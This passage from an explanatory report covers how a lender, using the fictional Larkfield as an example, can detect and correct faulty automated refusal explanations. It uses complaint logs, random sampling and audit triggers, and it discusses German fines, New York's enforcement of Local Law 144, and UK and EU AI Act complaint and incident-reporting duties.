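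In the meantime, nearly every letter has at least one reader with a strong interest in whether it is right. Applicants' complaints and questions can reveal new faults within days if Larkfield records them and investigates their causes.

### What complaints and samples each miss

Suppose 2% of Larkfield's 40,000 letters a year give wrong reasons, and one in 200 of the people who receive those 800 letters complains. Larkfield will get about four complaints. A random sample of 299 letters would contain about six errors, which the auditor could use to estimate how common the fault is. The auditor can't estimate this from four complaints, because 40 wrong letters would produce the same number if one recipient in ten complained. The four complaints may also be hard to pick out. If one in 1,000 people with a correct letter complains, Larkfield will get another 39.

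A sample does worse when the fault is rare. If a fault affects only 40 people, or one letter in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 299 includes any of them is

1 − 0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 26%.

A single complaint may reveal the fault, but the chance of receiving one depends on how often people complain. If one recipient in 200 complains, the chance of at least one complaint from those 40 people is only 18%, compared with over 98% if one in ten complains.

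The complaint rate depends largely on whether people can tell that something is wrong. Complaints are good at revealing factual errors, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, while random samples and tests of the model are better at finding reasons that are plausible but false.

### From one complaint to a correction

Daniel Price, another fictional applicant, applies for a loan through Larkfield's mobile form. His refusal letter gives his short time in his job as the main reason. He has worked at the same bakery for 11 years, and he emails Larkfield to point this out.

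Larkfield should log the email with its date, how it arrived and Daniel's own words. A clerk who records only "customer disputes decision" loses the detail that could help identify the fault. Requests for reasons belong in the same log, because a question like "which job do you mean?" can point to the same fault, and people who phone with a question rarely call it a complaint.

Staff then use the reference number of Daniel's refusal to find it in the decision log, where the input is "months in current job: 11". When they recompute the reasons from that input, they get exactly the reasons in Daniel's letter, so a hasty reviewer might close the complaint. But when staff compare the input with his application, they find that the mobile form asked for years, Daniel typed 11, and the import program treated his answer as months.

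The type of fault determines who else might be affected and what Larkfield has to put right. The table gives a simple classification.

| Fault | What a recipient might notice | Where to look for others | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A fact in the letter is untrue | Decisions using data from the same source | New score, decision and letter |
| Wrong model version or cut-off | Usually nothing | Every decision made with that version or cut-off | New decision and letter |
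| Faulty explanation method | A reason seems odd, though the facts are right | Every letter computed with the same settings | Letter with the right reasons |
| Wrong phrase | The letter describes something unfamiliar | Every letter that used the phrase | Letter with the right wording |
| Failed delivery | No letter, or one that breaks off | Refusals with no matching record of a complete letter | Letter, and more time to ask for a review |
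| Poor human review | No answer, or an answer without reasons | Other reviews by the same team | New review by someone else |
| No fault, but the reader misunderstood | A promise that the letter never made | Similar questions in the complaints log | Clearer wording |

Daniel's application contained a wrong input, so both his score and his letter are wrong. Staff should search every application made on the mobile form since its launch 12 days earlier, including those whose letters gave other reasons. They find 40 refused applicants who were given wrong reasons. They should also check the approved applicants, since the error may have raised their interest rates. To test whether the error extends beyond the mobile form, they can read 59 random refusals from the older web form. If none has the error, they can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 5% of web-form refusals.

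Before repairing the import program, Larkfield should save a copy of it, or nobody will be able to reproduce the fault later. It then scores the 40 people again with the right figures. If nine of them now qualify, Larkfield offers them their loans and sends the other 31 new letters, with more time to request a review. Repairing only the program would help future applicants but leave these 40 with the wrong reasons and, in nine cases, the wrong decision.

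The fault then goes into a monthly report to Larkfield's internal auditors, with its cause, the number of people affected and the date the last of them received a correction. If the fault is in the provider's software, the provider needs to know as well, because other lenders may have the same problem. Some faults also have to go to a regulator.

Finally, someone decides whether to retest. The last audit did not cover the mobile form, so the auditor should follow one application made on that form from start to finish and draw a sample of mobile refusals.

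The auditor also has to check how Larkfield handles complaints. Staff who built the import program have a reason to conclude that Daniel typed the wrong number. If Larkfield closed 38 of its 43 complaints as "no fault", the auditor can reinvestigate all 38, which takes much less work than reading 299 letters.

### When to reopen the audit

Larkfield should write down in advance which events will reopen the audit, because managers with a clean report may be reluctant to pay for more tests. Most changes require testing only part of the process.

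| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version | Follow a new case through the process, test the model's explanations for faithfulness and draw a new sample of letters |
| New explanation method, settings or reference data | Run the same old cases both ways, count the changed reasons and repeat the faithfulness tests |
| New model input or phrase | Run invented applications that should produce the new phrase |
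| New application form, data supplier or letter template | Compare inputs with their source, and letters with the decision log |
| Two complaints with the same confirmed cause | Search for everyone affected and sample that part of the process |
| An unusual number of similar complaints | Investigate each one, then draw a random sample |
| A sudden change in how often a reason appears | Find out whether the applicants, the model or the software changed |
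| Complaints almost stop | Send test complaints by every available route |
| New law or court ruling | Check the audit criteria and retest letters that the change affects |

Larkfield has to define "unusual". If it normally receives two complaints a month that a stated reason is untrue, chance alone would produce six or more in about 1.7% of months, or once every five years. Six seems a reasonable trigger for one type of complaint, but applying it to ten types would produce about two false alarms a year. Raising the trigger to seven would cut this to about one every two years. Larkfield doesn't need this calculation when two complaints have the same confirmed cause, because it already knows that the fault is real.

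Monitoring how often each reason appears can catch faults that nobody complains about, but only large ones. If time in the job normally appears in 30% of letters, Larkfield sends about 230 letters a week that mention it, and in most weeks chance will move that number by up to about 25 either way. The fault in Daniel's case added about 23 a week, too few to stand out.

If a provider updates its model every month, a full audit after each update would be impractical. Larkfield could instead read 25 random letters a month, or 300 a year. If a new fault affected 10% of letters, Larkfield would have a 93% chance of finding an example in the first month. For a fault affecting 2%, the chance would be 40% in the first month and 78% after three. The annual total is about the same as a single sample of 299, but Larkfield would find common faults much sooner.

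### Two German fines

In two German cases, companies automatically refused credit cards to people with good credit and then failed to explain why when they asked.

In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank had refused to give a customer a comprehensible explanation of an automated rejection, according to the authority's summary of its annual report, BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a GDPR fines database, names the bank and adds that the customer had a high income and complained to the authority. The lack of reasons also made it harder for him to contest the decision. The authority found that the bank had breached his right of access, the safeguards for automated decisions and the general duty of transparency. In IAPP's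 *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*, the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, says that affected people "must be able to understand the automated decision".

The Hamburg authority announced a larger fine of €492,000 in September 2025. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) describes a financial company that had used an algorithm to turn down several customers despite their good credit. When they asked for reasons, the company's answers did not meet the legal requirements. The authority reduced the fine substantially because the company cooperated and put considerable effort into improving how it handles such requests. The company accepted the fine. The authority did not disclose how it had learned of the case.

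Both companies were at fault for giving customers too little information, though neither authority reported that the reasons given were false. Each company could have found the problem by searching its records for requests that had received no specific answer. An audit based only on error rates might have missed the Berlin case, because one bad answer among many could fall within a 5% tolerance. An auditor should therefore examine every refusal to explain as well as a random sample of the answers.

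The customers in these cases also had good reason to be surprised. Somebody with three missed payments may accept a refusal without questioning it, even if the stated reason is wrong. Complaints therefore probably under-represent people who expected a refusal, so a lender shouldn't assume that the groups who complain least receive the best explanations.

Few complaints to a regulator end in a fine. In 2023, BlnBDI received 5,537 complaints and requests for advice from affected people. It issued 139 reprimands and two orders, and imposed €549,410 in fines, more than half of which came from the fine against the bank. A company that relies on the regulator to identify its faults may not learn of them for a long time.

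### New York's missing complaints

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use one must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates that they use it and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The law doesn't require employers to explain individual rejections, but its enforcement is a good test of how well relying on complaints works.

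In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The auditors therefore called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the agency.

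Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff sent many of the test callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The website gave no explicit instructions for making such complaints, and existing records often omitted the nature of the complaint or its outcome. The agency had not looked into why it received so few complaints.

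If Larkfield lost calls at the same rate, on average only one of its four expected complaints would reach the right team, and about 32% of the time none would. A manager who saw an empty log might conclude that the letters were fine. An auditor can check with little effort by sending 20 test complaints. If all of them appear in the log under the right heading, the auditor can be 95% confident that Larkfield loses fewer than about 14% of complaints.

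The comptroller's auditors also repeated the agency's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The agency had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems, concerning matters such as the bias auditor's independence, the data and the method. Some of these might turn out to be acceptable. But according to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding what counted as a breach.

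The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published their audits. The group therefore excluded employers that had published nothing, which might have been breaking the law more seriously. If those employers had also failed to notify their candidates, the candidates would not have known they had a reason to complain.

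The agency told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it focused on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions, staff training and better tracking, and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research the low number of complaints or set up a process for finding breaches that nobody complains about. A small agency can't investigate every employer, but a lack of complaints isn't evidence of compliance when most test complaints don't reach the agency.

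### The UK's complaints duty

Since 19 June 2026, every organisation in the UK that handles personal data has had to run a complaints process. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added this duty to the Data Protection Act 2018. ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026) lists the requirements: a clear way to complain, an acknowledgement within 30 days, an appropriate investigation and a reply giving the outcome. According to Trethowans' *New complaints process required by the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026), organisations must take appropriate steps without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed deadline for the outcome.

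An applicant could use this process if a lender doesn't tell her about an automated decision, ignores her request for access or bases its decision on wrong data. She is unlikely to call any of these a data protection complaint, so staff have to recognise them from what she describes. If the lender files her email under "lending disputes", it may miss the deadline and overlook the fault.

Osborne Clarke's *UK ICO explains the Data (Use and Access) Act's new data protection* (2026) notes that an automatic reply is enough to acknowledge a complaint sent by email, and that organisations can adapt an existing complaints process. A record of acknowledgements is therefore weak evidence that anyone investigated. The 30 days allowed for acknowledgement are also far too long a target for finding faults. The fault behind Daniel's complaint produced more than three wrong letters a day, so if Larkfield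 took the full 30 days to open his email, about 100 more people would get one.

The regulator plans to use the number of complaints, and changes in that number, to spot possible breaches and decide whether to intervene. This could help it choose which lenders to examine, but an organisation that advertises its complaints process well may receive more complaints than one that hides its contact details. The regulator would therefore do better to compare each organisation's complaint numbers with its own past numbers, and look for sudden falls as well as rises.

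People usually have to complain to the organisation before the regulator will consider their case. This is sensible when the organisation can correct a mistake in a day. It also means the organisation's log may be the only record of a fault, so an auditor should check it for complaints that staff closed without tracing the cause.

### Monitoring and reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse information about how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, including information from deployers such as lenders. This can reveal faults that no single lender would notice. If ten lenders use the same model and each receives four complaints about the same stated reason for a decision, each may miss the pattern, but a provider that receives all 40 will probably see it.

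The provider must describe its monitoring in a plan that is part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to impose a standard template, but in 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Under Article 72, providers must check whether their systems still meet the Act's technical requirements. These don't include the deployer's duty to explain decisions to affected people, so a provider could follow its plan fully without looking at any letters. A lender should ask the provider to include complaints about explanations in the plan.

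Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents* to the national authority that supervises AI systems. European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines, all of which are upper limits:

- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if a person has died;
- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states.

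The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. A provider that immediately replaces faulty explanation software could break this rule, even with good intentions. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

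The 15-day period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the complaints log may determine whether a report was late. Article 73 does not define awareness. If a complaint arrives on 1 March and staff confirm the malfunction on 12 March, the period ends on 16 March if awareness starts with the complaint, or 27 March if it starts with the confirmation. An organisation that leaves complaints unread for weeks would be unwise to rely on the later date.

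A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. If the provider doesn't respond within 24 hours, the reporting duties pass to the deployer under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Larkfield's counterpart in the EU would therefore need to log when it contacted its provider.

Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has breached the Act to complain to the supervising authority. Complainants need not be affected by the decision themselves, so a campaign group that has collected 50 similar letters could complain. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision, whereas someone who complains to a data protection authority under the GDPR is entitled to learn the outcome. Where the Commission's AI Office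 supervises a system, it can use its powers in response to a complaint before it opens a formal investigation.

All three articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, they probably have no practical effect on credit, hiring and public benefits until 2 December 2027. People can already use Article 85 to complain about breaches of the parts of the Act that are in force, such as the bans on certain practices, but a complaint about an unexplained loan refusal would have little legal basis before that date.

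The Act's exemption for older systems also covers monitoring and incident reporting. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) sees gaps in incident reporting that go well beyond explanations. He argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### When a wrong explanation is a serious incident

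A malfunction or other incident involving an AI system counts as a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several listed harms. The one relevant to refusal letters, quoted in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Most of the others, such as death or serious damage to property, have little to do with these letters.

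The definition requires "serious" harm to health or property, but has no such qualifier for breaches of rights. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions helps to protect it. Read literally, the definition would therefore cover a malfunction that leads a bank to give one customer a false explanation. The opposing argument is that the word "serious" in the term itself must mean something, and that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle if every wrong letter counted.

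The table applies the definition to four faults at an EU lender. The answers are interpretations, and no court has confirmed them.

| Fault | Serious incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's explanation software names the wrong factors in 800 answers to access requests | Probably | A malfunction led the lender to breach the GDPR many times |
| The lender's own table contains a wrong phrase | Doubtful | The AI system worked, unless the table counts as part of it |
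| Staff ignore an access request | Probably not | The lender breached the GDPR, but the AI system did not cause it |
| An accurate explanation reveals that the model penalises people for their ethnic origin | Probably, because of the discrimination | The explanation is evidence of the breach, not the cause |

If the provider in the first row sold the same software to banks in several countries, the fault might also be a widespread infringement, which would cut the deadline from 15 days to two.

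The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September. Latham & Watkins say the draft clarifies the conditions for a serious incident and that a final version will follow the consultation. The draft also covers overlaps with other reporting rules. Under Article 73, some providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, which are the least clearly defined category of serious incident.

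DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. An organisation can reduce the uncertainty by setting its own threshold in advance, such as reporting any malfunction that gives false reasons to ten or more people. The threshold wouldn't bind an authority, which might expect a report even when a fault affects only one person. For each fault below the threshold, the organisation should record why it didn't report the fault and which version of the guidance it used, so that an auditor can check whether it treated similar faults alike.
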